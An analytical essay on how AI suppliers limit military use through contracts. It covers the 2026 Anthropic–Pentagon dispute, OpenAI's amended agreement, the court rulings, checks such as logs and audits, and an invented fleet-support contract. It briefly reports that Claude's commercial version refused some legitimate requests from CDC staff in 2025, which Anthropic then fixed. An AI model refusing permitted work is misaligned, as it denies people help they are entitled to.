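| Forbid named uses | Anthropic's ban on "mass surveillance of Americans" | Allowed |
| Permit only named uses | An invented example: "solely to forecast engine failures in transport aircraft" | Forbidden until both sides agree to it |
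| Accept all lawful uses | The Pentagon's "any lawful use" | Allowed if lawful |

Refusing all military work is the easiest limit to apply, because the supplier only has to know who the customer is. But it denies the army bomb detectors and evacuation software, and it fails if the army gets the product through a contractor. Companies can also drop such a policy quickly. The Washington Times (2024) reported that OpenAI removed its ban in January 2024 so that its work with the Pentagon could proceed.

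A supplier that forbids only specific uses can keep most of its business and focus on preventing the uses it considers worst. It has to define those uses well and revise the list regularly, because the contract allows anything the list omits.

A contract that permits only named uses works well for narrow products. A company whose software forecasts engine failures loses little by listing the aircraft it may be used on, and the customer must then get permission before using it on unlisted aircraft, such as bombers. This approach is impractical for a language model that thousands of staff use for different jobs, because they would keep needing permission for new uses.

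A contract that allows all lawful uses leaves decisions to officials who answer to voters and courts, and nobody has to consult a company during a battle. But the law allows some things that many suppliers oppose, such as profiling residents from bought data, and the customer usually decides for itself what is lawful. Albergotti (2026) reports in *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT* that OpenAI deliberated for months over whether its employees would accept such terms.

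### Anthropic's two exceptions

The main test of these choices was a 2026 dispute over Claude, Anthropic's language model, which American defence and intelligence agencies had used since 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the policy for military users allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. It had always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

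In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction on Claude as a condition of deploying it on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for AI tools. On 9 January 2026 the secretary of defense, Pete Hegseth, ordered that all Pentagon contracts for AI services include "any lawful use" language. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two.

In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), gave different reasons for limiting mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. He called mass domestic surveillance incompatible with democratic values and thought that where it is legal, this is only because the law has not caught up with AI. He argued that current models are too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons, but that such weapons might one day prove critical to national defence,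 and said Anthropic had offered to help make them more reliable.

An objection based on unreliability should lapse once the models are good enough, so a careful clause would specify which tests they must pass. Better models strengthen the objection to surveillance, because they make surveillance cheaper and more thorough. The two objections did overlap a little, since Anthropic also warned in emails to the Pentagon that Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended, a fault that a better model might not have.

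Anthropic's exceptions still allowed many military and surveillance uses. Amodei supported surveillance for lawful foreign intelligence and described partially autonomous weapons like those in Ukraine as vital. The exceptions also allowed AI-assisted targeting with human approval, so an engineer who wanted no part in choosing targets could not have relied on them. Tillipman's *Military AI Policy by Contract* (2026) cites a Washington Post report that Claude was generating proposed targets for the Iran campaign inside the Maven Smart System. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) reports that when Bloomberg asked whether the company's tools had played a part in the strike on the Iranian school, Amodei did not know.

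### The Pentagon's objection

The Pentagon mainly argued that an elected government, not a vendor, decides how the armed forces fight. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. Thayer (2026) makes the case more calmly for the America First Policy Institute in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*. Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but thinks a supplier of mission-critical AI creates too much uncertainty if it reserves control over lawful uses.

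Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said that Anthropic's leaders had suggested in December 2025 that the Pentagon could call them in real time to request an exception. The offer would have made the policy more flexible, but no commander wants to telephone a company in the middle of an attack, which is a good argument against a supplier taking part in operations. Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, denied that Anthropic had ever wanted a role in operational decisions.

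The argument is weaker against a limit that both sides agree to in advance. A company that refuses to sell something leaves the government free to buy it elsewhere, and Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other vendors. Some surveillance may also be lawful only because legislators never considered it. If so, allowing it hardly carries out a democratic decision.

Instead of simply choosing another vendor, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days on 24 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant to keep saboteurs out of military systems, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei pointed out that Hegseth was threatening to treat Claude as both dangerous and essential.

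Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The formal letter that arrived on 4 March was narrower. It barred Anthropic from supplying national security systems. The Pentagon gave its own offices 180 days to remove Claude.

### OpenAI's agreement and its amendments

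OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified networks within hours of Hegseth's announcement. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later admitted that the deal was rushed and "looked opportunistic and sloppy". Hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees signed a letter supporting Anthropic's position, and some users boycotted ChatGPT. Altman then announced amendments to the agreement on 2 March.

| | Anthropic's position | OpenAI's agreement, as announced |
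|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans | No intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, "consistent with applicable laws" |
| Weapons | No fully autonomous weapons | Limits that refer to existing law and Pentagon policy |
| Who interprets the limit | The supplier | The government, at least at first |
| Means of enforcement | The contract | The contract, software controls and cleared staff |

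Under the new surveillance clause, the system "shall not be intentionally used" for domestic surveillance of Americans. OpenAI also said that Pentagon intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a new agreement to use its services.

Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, finds two weaknesses in the clause. The words "consistent with applicable laws" probably let the government interpret the limit, and the word "intentionally" may excuse a great deal. Suppose an analyst asks the model to map a foreign suspect's contacts, and the result includes the names and movements of 400 Americans. Because the analyst was investigating a foreigner, the Pentagon could say it did not intend domestic surveillance. A better clause would define surveillance by what the system produces, or require staff to delete information about Americans like this.

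When compared with Anthropic, OpenAI argued that its limits were easier to enforce because its models would run only in the cloud, its safety software would stay in place, and its cleared staff would be involved. The argument is reasonable, since Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its policy on military networks. But Hegseth's January memo told the Pentagon to use models without usage policies that might limit lawful military work. Tillipman notes that it is unclear which provision would prevail if OpenAI's software blocked a lawful request.

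### Google's pledge and the released contracts

After an employee protest in 2018, Google published AI principles in which it promised not to build weapons, or surveillance technology that violated international norms. It removed this pledge in February 2025. Such a pledge is weaker than a contract because the company can withdraw it without anyone else's agreement.

In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements to use commercial AI on its classified networks. DW lists seven companies, including Google, OpenAI and SpaceX. The Decoder's *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals to build an "AI-first fighting force"* adds Oracle and quotes the permitted purpose as "lawful operational use". One contractor said its agreement required human oversight in certain situations (Altoona Mirror, 2026). Hundreds of Google employees had just urged their chief executive to refuse classified work. They feared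 that harmful uses could occur without their knowledge, the Miami Herald reports.

The public still knows little about the terms. The Intercept sued for the contracts and obtained more than 400 pages, many of them heavily redacted. Most concern the agreements of up to $200 million each that Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI signed in July 2025. Besides providing access to a chatbot, the companies promised to give briefings on the risks of their own models, run simulated exercises with the Pentagon, and refine models for intelligence analysis and "autonomous systems". In return, they could receive briefings on military operations.

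An amendment to OpenAI's agreement, dated 27 February 2026, lets the company's engineers work with combatant commands, the headquarters that run American military operations. The government blacked out the amendment's entire "System Oversight" section. The released Google and xAI documents have no such section, but this is weak evidence that those companies have no oversight terms, because The Intercept was still waiting for the documents on their classified work.

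Another disputed clause calls for a model with "minimal refusal rates". *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that a government lawyer confirmed the clause came from the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation within hours. OpenAI says that the document was a draft and that it rejected this wording, but the released papers are not marked as drafts. The clause shows what the Pentagon wanted in early 2026, but not whether OpenAI accepted it.

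### Two courts and two laws

Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two laws. On 27 August 2026, Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in Northern California ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim. Lin found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism and had denied it a fair hearing. The law in this case, section 3252, concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system, and Lin held that Anthropic did not fit the definition. The ruling did not require the Pentagon to buy Claude, and Lin wrote that it was free to choose its vendors.

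On 25 September the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit ruled two to one for the Pentagon under the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains that this law covers "any person" who might manipulate a product to deny its function. The majority did not doubt Anthropic's noble intentions, but held that no bad motive is necessary because the definition depends on what the company did, not why it did it.

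Judge Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" appears alongside words such as "sabotage" and therefore means something deceptive. On her reading, the law does not apply to a company that openly enforces its contract terms.

The two rulings can both stand because they apply different definitions, so the exclusion under the 2018 law remains in force. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that on 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The request was still pending on 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018.

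The September decision matters to any supplier with a use restriction. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) warns that the decision treats ordinary, openly agreed licence terms as hostile acts. CCIA is a trade association for technology companies and supported Anthropic in court, but Henderson raised a similar concern. A company that replaces Anthropic could face the same choice between accepting the Pentagon's terms and being officially labelled a security risk.

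That limits the choice among the four kinds of terms, at least in the United States. A small firm whose customers are mostly military contractors could lose most of its income if the Pentagon excluded it. Settling the restriction before the first sale may be safer, because a customer that already depends on the product has more reason to fight the restriction. But Anthropic's restrictions were in place from the start, and the Pentagon was already using Claude under them when it asked the company to drop them.

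### Why contracts make weak policy

Tillipman thinks the deeper problem is that the United States is using contracts to settle questions that belong in public law. Unlike a statute, which legislators debate in public and which applies to everyone, a contract binds only the parties that signed it, and they can change it privately. OpenAI's surveillance terms changed within days because of a public backlash, and the public learned about the change from Altman's social media post.

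Enforcement is also weak. Under an ordinary federal contract, a company that disagrees with the government usually has to keep working and seek compensation later. The AI agreements may instead be "other transactions", a flexible type of deal outside the main procurement rules. The company would then have only the remedies it negotiated. If the model reaches the army inside another company's product, the developer may have no direct contract with the government for that use, and its rights would then depend on its agreement with the other company.

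A supplier can end the contract, but too late to prevent the use it objected to. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that the administration would have used government powers to keep Claude if Anthropic had told the military to stop using it before a replacement was ready.

These arguments make a convincing case for legislation, but they don't justify leaving the restriction out of contracts in the meantime. A clause gives employees a definite term to cite, and it can require a customer to explain a new use before starting it. Contracts can also cover details that a legislature would never address, such as which staff may search an archive. Secrecy also makes legislation hard to enforce, because a court or an inspector still has to find out what happened on a classified network.

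### Five ways to check

On military networks, Anthropic's restrictions were "a purely contractual limit", in the words of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Anthropic could not see what military users typed. A safeguard scored each request for risk, but it could not block anything, and Anthropic could not read the scores. If the Pentagon had broken the terms, Anthropic would probably have learned of it from a journalist.

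| Check | What it can detect or prevent | On a classified network | On a disconnected device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usage logs | Requests that suggest a forbidden use | Only cleared people may read them | Nobody sees them until someone collects them |
| On-site staff | How people actually use the output | Staff cannot freely report to their employer | Staff cannot accompany every device |
| Audits | Patterns across many requests | The customer can limit access | Records may be missing |
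| Technical limits | Some forbidden requests, before they run | They work if the customer keeps them in place | The owner may be able to remove them |
| Withdrawal | Further use | The customer may have to carry it out | Often impossible |

A usage log can record the request, the user and the time, but it rarely shows what people did next. If an officer asks a model to rank 40 vehicles by threat, people may use the ranking to decide which convoy to avoid or which vehicle to strike. A useful log therefore also needs to record where the output went. As a partial solution, a government inspector outside the chain of command could read Claude's risk scores, which are currently unread, and report the number of breaches without disclosing secrets.

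On-site staff can see that connection. OpenAI's engineers may notice, for example, that a tool for summarising reports now sends coordinates to a strike team. But they see only what the customer shows them, and secrecy rules may prevent them from telling the colleagues who decide whether to continue the work. Altman told employees that they do not get to make operational decisions. The engineers' main job is to make the product useful, and one who objects too often may be invited less often.

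*Audits* check a sample of past requests for breaches, and larger samples are more likely to include one. If one request in 1,000 breaks the terms, an auditor who reads 500 at random has a 39 per cent chance of finding at least one breach (1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰ = 0.39), and one who reads 3,000 has a 95 per cent chance. These figures assume that the log is complete and that the auditor recognises every breach. Microsoft's outside reviewers could not open the Israeli defence ministry's files and had to rely on business records. The Brennan Center for Justice doubts that even the Pentagon, as the customer, always has the data it needs to monitor proprietary products.

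Technical limits act before harm occurs. A classifier can block requests to build profiles of everybody in a city, and a supplier can provide its model without a connection to weapons. Limits that depend on context are harder to program, because a list of coordinates does not show whether a human will review the model's answer. Technical limits can also block too much. In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, whose staff have legitimate reasons to ask about dangerous diseases. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this.

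*Withdrawal* works best when the supplier runs the service. If the customer holds a copy of the model, the supplier can withhold the next version but cannot withdraw the current one. Running models only in the cloud gives the supplier more control, which is OpenAI's strongest argument. But a classified cloud is still the government's network, so the supplier may need the government to cut off access.

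### Starlink and the Ukrainian drones

SpaceX had much more control over Starlink, its satellite internet service, than Anthropic had over Claude. Ukraine's army came to depend on Starlink soon after the Russian invasion of February 2022. A year later SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, said the company had taken steps to stop Ukrainian forces from using it to control drones. She did not object to military communications, but said SpaceX had never meant Starlink to be used as a weapon.

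A satellite operator can enforce some limits directly, because every terminal has to connect to its network. SpaceX can tell where a terminal is and how fast it is moving, and can refuse it service. It could, for instance, cut off any terminal that moves at more than 100 kilometres per hour. That would stop a fast drone but not a slow one, and it would treat a scouting drone, an attack drone and an evacuation helicopter alike, because the operator doesn't know what each one is carrying.

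Shotwell's distinction was hard to apply for the same reason. A commander can use an ordinary video call to direct artillery, so "communications" includes a good deal of targeting. The limit on drones removed one way of attacking, but Starlink was still used for targeting.

The same control worries customers. In September 2022 Musk refused a Ukrainian request to extend Starlink coverage to the area around Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet. He said that SpaceX would have become complicit in a major act of war. Reuters reported in 2025 that he had also ordered engineers to cut coverage in parts of southern Ukraine that autumn, during a Ukrainian advance, though SpaceX called the report inaccurate. Stopping a service that troops already rely on is morally different from refusing to start one, because the troops may have planned around it. In 2023 the Pentagon began paying for Starlink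 in Ukraine under its own contract, which gave the US government more say over the service.

### What counting exported weapons can establish

Governments have checked exported arms for decades. The Pentagon's Golden Sentry programme monitors weapons that the US government transfers to other states, and the State Department's Blue Lantern programme checks commercial exports. For sensitive items such as portable anti-aircraft missiles, staff must regularly check serial numbers against the records.

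Even this simple count is difficult in a war. The Pentagon's inspector general reported in January 2024 that, as of June 2023, inventories were overdue for about $1 billion of the $1.7 billion in sensitive equipment that the United States had sent to Ukraine. The Pentagon could not be sure where this equipment was, partly because few inspectors could go near the front. The evaluation did not examine whether any of it had been stolen.

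A complete inventory would still not show how the owner used the weapons. GAO reported in 2022 that the State Department could not show that it had investigated any possible misuse of American equipment by Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, despite years of air strikes that killed civilians in Yemen. Another GAO report that year described how Guatemalan authorities had misused Jeeps that the Pentagon had supplied for anti-smuggling task forces, though the Jeeps were not missing. GAO found that the Pentagon had never evaluated whether its Golden Sentry program gave reasonable assurance that recipients used equipment as intended.

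Counting items is almost useless for software, because someone can copy a model and leave the original in place. An inspector would do better to count user accounts and connections to other systems and compare them with the list in the contract. If 40 of a maintenance product's 300 accounts belong to an intelligence unit, the inspector has good reason to ask why, and can do so without reading any classified requests.

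### Cutting off service in a war

Every means of enforcing a restriction also gives the supplier some power over the customer. Michael's memo warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic could do this. Anthropic cannot "access, alter, or shut down" a deployed model, and the Pentagon tests each new version before use. The D.C. Circuit majority answered that the Pentagon cannot keep using AI that is "trapped in amber", so the Pentagon will always need new versions, and Anthropic decides how to train them.

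Both points seem correct, but they describe different dangers. A sudden shutdown in the middle of a battle was very unlikely with Claude, though it would be possible with a service like Starlink. Gradual dependence was a real problem. *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (Constantin, 2026) reports that 90 per cent of the Pentagon's classified AI work had left Anthropic by 10 September, six months after the order to remove Claude. The remaining tenth still ran on Claude, even though the Pentagon had hurried the move. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that officials expected to finish within weeks.

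The danger of cutting off military software depends on what it does, but a single contractual right to "terminate the service" covers every use in the same way. If a supplier cuts off an air-defence system during a raid, people under attack may die, whatever the customer did wrong elsewhere. Losing a tool that proposes targets would slow an army's attacks, so soldiers who need support may die, but civilians may also be spared. An army can usually do without its spare-parts forecasts for a week.

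A supplier can reduce the danger by selling the functions separately and agreeing in advance which ones it may withdraw. Microsoft did something similar when it disabled particular services for one Israeli unit while continuing its own cybersecurity work. A contract could guarantee missile warnings until the fighting ends but let the supplier suspend face matching as soon as it finds a breach. Separating the functions costs money, and a customer may still move data from one to another.

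The notice period is harder to set. Anthropic promised to keep supplying Claude for as long as the transition required, which protected troops who relied on it. But a supplier that makes the same promise after discovering mass surveillance could help with it for another six months. Long notice therefore suits disagreements about future uses, while after a serious breach the supplier needs the right to suspend one function immediately. The customer can protect itself by keeping a second supplier ready, but a supplier that is easy to replace has less power to insist on its limits.

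## One mixed contract sorted step by step

Military AI contracts often combine several kinds of use. The agreements that The Intercept obtained covered applications from "warfighting" to logistics and intelligence, and later versions added work whose descriptions the government redacted. The contract below is much simpler and is invented, as are the company, the customer and all the figures.

A defence ministry wants a software company to provide "vehicle fleet support" for 600 army lorries. Armed groups often ambush the army's convoys in a border province. The software must read repair records, plan convoy routes and analyse drone images for threats. It would run on the company's servers, where the company can log every request. The company is willing to work for the army but does not want to help choose targets.

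### What the ministry is buying

A reviewer cannot tell from the words "fleet support" what the software computes, so the reviewer traces each component separately.

| Component | Function | Kind of use, as sold | What someone would add for a more harmful use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair reader | Finds names, dates and faults in text and sorts them by urgency | Logistical | Intercepted messages in place of repair records |
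| Route planner | Finds the path with the lowest total risk | Logistical | Enemy depots as starting points and destinations |
| Image analysis | Labels objects in drone images and gives their positions | Defensive | A connection to the army's target files |

The repair reader may be the easiest to repurpose, even though it looks the most harmless. If it is a general language model, an intelligence officer can paste in a transcript and ask for names and places without any engineering work. The company could avoid most of this risk by supplying a small model that only fills in the fields of a repair form.

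The word "threat" needs a definition. A roadside bomb threatens a convoy, but so does an artillery battery 20 kilometres away, and looking for the battery is the first step towards shelling it. The reviewer asks the ministry to limit the image analysis to dangers within 2 kilometres of a planned route.

### Applying the tests

The repair reader does well on the safety tests because a mechanic can inspect the lorry before acting on the output. The main danger is a missed brake fault. In the ICRC's terms, this work only maintains the army's capacity to fight. Regular convoys are similar, but delivering shells to guns in action is part of the fighting, so the reviewer wants separate approval for any trip tied to an attack.

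Image analysis is harder to judge. A needless detour does little harm and a missed bomb may kill a crew, so the engineers set the software to warn whenever it estimates at least a 2 per cent chance of an ambush, accepting that many warnings will be false. This low threshold is sensible for choosing a road, but it makes the output dangerous as a source of targets. The army's own lawyers might accept this argument for a restriction even if they do not share the company's moral objection.

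The reviewer therefore accepts the repair reader, the route planner with limits, and image analysis for warnings only, and rules out any work on target files.

### A restriction for each component

"For defensive purposes only" would be a poor clause, because the log cannot show why an officer wanted a position. Similarly, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), software that screens requests may enforce a ban on all content about cybersecurity more easily than a ban on content used for offensive cyber operations. The draft clauses therefore limit what goes into each component, what comes out and who receives it.

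| Component | Draft restriction | Evidence of a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Repair reader | "The service shall process only maintenance records for the vehicles in Schedule A." | Text with no listed vehicle number; accounts that belong to an intelligence unit |
| Route planner | "The service shall plan routes only for the customer's own vehicles, between places in Schedule B. Any trip tied to a planned attack needs separate written approval." | An enemy depot as a destination; loads or departure times taken from an attack plan |
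| Image analysis | "The service shall warn convoys of dangers within 2 kilometres of a planned route. The customer shall not copy its output into a target file." | Requests about places with no planned convoy; strike staff among the recipients; warnings that turn up in target files |

The company could give each warning a serial number and let an agreed inspector search the target files for those numbers. This would catch an officer who copied the whole warning, but not one who deleted the number. The warning could also name a stretch of road instead of giving exact coordinates, since a driver only needs to know which road to avoid. But an escort under fire does need the exact position, and the drone's crew can often work out the position themselves, so this would slow repurposing but not prevent it.

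The invented contract should copy two ideas from OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The amended surveillance clause expressly covers "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information", which a ban on unlawful surveillance alone would leave out. OpenAI also says that its contract refers to the surveillance and weapons rules as they stood at signing, so a later change in the law would not loosen the limits.

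Its human-approval clause is a weaker template, because it bars the AI from taking over high-stakes decisions only where existing law or policy already requires a person to approve them. If the company wants an analyst to check every image warning, it has to write that requirement into the contract.

### The 100 requests about target files

Suppose the company signs the contract. Six months later, its log for one month shows 10,000 requests: 8,000 for maintenance, 1,500 for routes, 400 for image analysis and 100 for target files. A manager could truthfully report that 99 per cent were for the kinds of work the ministry had bought.

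Someone should read the 100 entries before drawing any conclusion. If the program that sorts the log mislabels 1 per cent of ordinary requests as target work, it will produce about 100 such entries even in a month with no target work. Reading them should take one person a day or two.

If they are genuine, even a small number is a concern. *Severe Human Rights Impact*, a definition for companies that report on human rights, measures severity by how grave the harm is, how many people it could affect and how far anyone could restore what they lost. The United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011) advise companies that cannot tackle every harm at once to start with the most severe ones and those that would become irreversible with delay.

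Suppose that 5 per cent of the outputs in each group are wrong. The 8,000 maintenance requests produce 400 errors, and if each wastes two hours of a mechanic's time, the army loses 800 hours. The 100 target requests produce five errors. If the army attacks one of those five places, it hits a wrong target every month. The maintenance errors would be equally serious only if 800 hours of work mattered as much as the people killed in that attack.

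The comparison is closer if maintenance errors also kill, since one missed brake fault a month could cause as many deaths as the wrong strike. But counting errors leaves out the other 95 target requests, in which the software worked correctly and may have helped the army kill the people it meant to kill. The company had decided not to take part in such killing, however accurate its software was.

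Counting requests can also understate the amount of work. If each target file lists 20 buildings, the 100 requests cover 2,000 buildings, more than the number of routes the software planned that month.

Some of the 100 may be protective; an analyst might have asked, for example, whether a building on the target list had become a school. That request still breaks the contract and affects what the army strikes, but the company may prefer to permit such checks under a new clause than to stop them.

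### Outputs that leave the log

The 400 image requests deserve as much attention as the 100. Suppose an officer asks for dangers along a road, downloads the answer as a spreadsheet and emails it to the staff who plan air strikes. The log would contain only an ordinary image request, because everything that makes it a targeting use happens on the army's computers.

Microsoft's *statement on the issues relating to technology services in Israel and Gaza* (2025) acknowledges the same limit. Screening software does not solve the problem either, because it can examine only what passes through it.

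The company can still look for indirect signs without opening the ministry's files, such as which accounts download results, how often, and whether a program collects them automatically at the same time each day. Smith told employees that Microsoft had disabled some of the Israeli defence ministry's services, a decision based partly on the ministry's storage use. A spreadsheet downloaded every morning by an account in the strike-planning office would be strong evidence of a breach. If the number of target requests fell after the company complained, that would be only weak evidence of compliance, because staff may have moved the work to another system.

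### What the company can do next

1. Save the log and identify the accounts, files and downloads behind the 100 requests.
2. Ask the ministry for an explanation within a few days. One unit may have misunderstood the terms.
3. Suspend image analysis for the accounts involved, but keep bomb warnings running for the convoys.
4. Make any renewal conditional on an inspection of the target files.
5. End the contract if the ministry refuses and the work continues.

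This order roughly follows the Guiding Principles. A company that contributes to an abuse should stop its own contribution and use its influence to reduce any remaining harm. If it has no influence and cannot gain any, it should consider leaving, after weighing the harm that leaving might do. The principles concern human rights, so they would not apply to a lawful strike on an enemy gun, but staff would still break this contract if they used the software to plan one.

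Under the principles, companies that have contributed to harm should also cooperate in putting it right. If a strike based on one of the 100 files hit civilians, the company should preserve the request and offer it to investigators. The company's log might be the only record outside the army of what the software recommended.

Leaving may not stop the work, because the ministry can take it elsewhere. Vincent reported that the Pentagon was poised in September 2026 to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October. Insisting on limits can also be expensive, since an appeals court let the Pentagon keep Anthropic off military contracts (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). A company that earns most of its income from one ministry should decide before signing whether it could afford the fifth step.

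### Changing one fact at a time

Each row of the table changes one fact in the original contract and leaves the others alone.

| Changed fact | Repair reader | Route planner | Image analysis | Target files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Accept | Accept with limits | Warnings only | Refuse |
| The customer is resisting an invasion | Accept | Accept, including trips for an attack | Warnings only | Possible, under a separate contract |
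| The customer is the invader | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| A person must check every output | Accept | Accept with limits | Warnings only, but safer | Refuse |
| The company publishes the model | Publish only a narrow version | Publish | Do not publish | No means of enforcement |
| The network is disconnected | Accept | Accept with limits | Only with an inspector | Refuse, but breaches are hard to detect |

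Changing whether the customer is a defender or an invader affects the most verdicts. A company that objected to target work because it distrusted the customer's wars might accept it for a country under invasion, while one that objects to all killing would not. Neither should use the existing image software for target work, because a just cause does not reduce false warnings.

The reviewer refuses the invader even the tool that reads repair records, since working lorries keep the invasion supplied. *The Traditional Theory of the Just War* describes a view on which soldiers without a just cause do wrong only if they break the rules on how to fight. This view doesn't excuse the supplier, because it is about soldiers, who may have no choice about serving, while a company can decline the contract. Critics of the traditional view take the cause into account, but *The Morality and Law of War* notes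 that they disagree about how much someone must contribute to a threat before becoming liable to attack. Reading repair records might contribute too little to make someone liable and still be a good reason to refuse the work.

The strongest objection to refusing the whole contract is that the bomb warnings would save conscripts who did not choose the war. A company could offer the warnings only for ambulances, if it could confirm that the army used them nowhere else.

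An analyst who spends ten minutes checking each of the 400 image requests needs about 67 hours a month, so a serious human check is feasible. It would catch some errors, but a target file would still be a targeting use rather than a logistical one. Checking the target files is much less practical. At ten minutes each, the 2,000 buildings would take 333 hours, or the full working time of about two analysts.

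A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who has them can run and modify the model. If the company published them, it would have no log of how the model was used and no access to suspend. RSIS (2025), a Singapore institute, points out that Meta's licence for its Llama 3 models prohibits military use but is hard to enforce once the models are public. CSET's *OpenAI’s Open-Weight Models Are Coming to the US Military* (2025) mentions that American forces and contractors see a use for open-weight models in secure, offline systems that they can customise.

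Publishing a model that reads only repair forms would do little harm. Keeping the image model private is worthwhile only if it outperforms models the army could already download. Even a small model may be good enough: *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that small-scale AI is often enough for narrow military tasks.

On a *disconnected network*, the ministry runs the model on computers that have no link to the company. The company would have no visibility and no "kill switch", the position Anthropic described to an appeals court, as Axios (2026) reported. Unlike with open weights, only one customer has the model, and the contract still binds that customer. The company could therefore accept image analysis if an independent inspector may read the logs on site. Without an inspector, it would rely entirely on the ministry's word for the component most likely to contribute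 to a strike.

### Shells on the night before an attack

Some disagreements would remain even if the company knew everything about the army's work. Suppose the army plans to attack at dawn. The evening before, a convoy must take shells to a depot 15 kilometres behind the guns, and other lorries will carry them forward overnight. The ministry asks for approval, as the contract requires, and wants one of the company's engineers to adjust the route from the operations centre.

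One reviewer would approve the trip because the convoy runs between two depots, nobody will fire the shells until another convoy has moved them, and the army would have to restock the depot sooner or later. The other would refuse because the shells are for one particular attack, the attack plan sets the trip's timing, and the engineer would be helping to carry out the attack.

The ICRC's guidance partly supports each of them, because this trip falls between its two examples of ammunition drivers, one going to a port and the other to a firing position at the front. In a similar case, the experts the ICRC consulted could not agree whether an armed group's bomb-makers are only building up its capacity to fight or already preparing a specific operation.

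The reviewers may also start from different legal standards. Krebsbach contrasts the ICRC's guidance with the US Defense Department's *Law of War Manual*, which gives more weight to how much an act helps one side fight. A reviewer who follows the manual could more easily conclude that the engineer would lose protection from attack.

The two reviewers disagree about whether a supplier becomes part of an attack by making it possible or only by helping to carry it out. More information about the convoy would not resolve this, because both already know what it carries, where it is going and why. The company could avoid the legal risk to its engineer by keeping its staff out of the operations centre, but it would still have to decide whether to plan the route.
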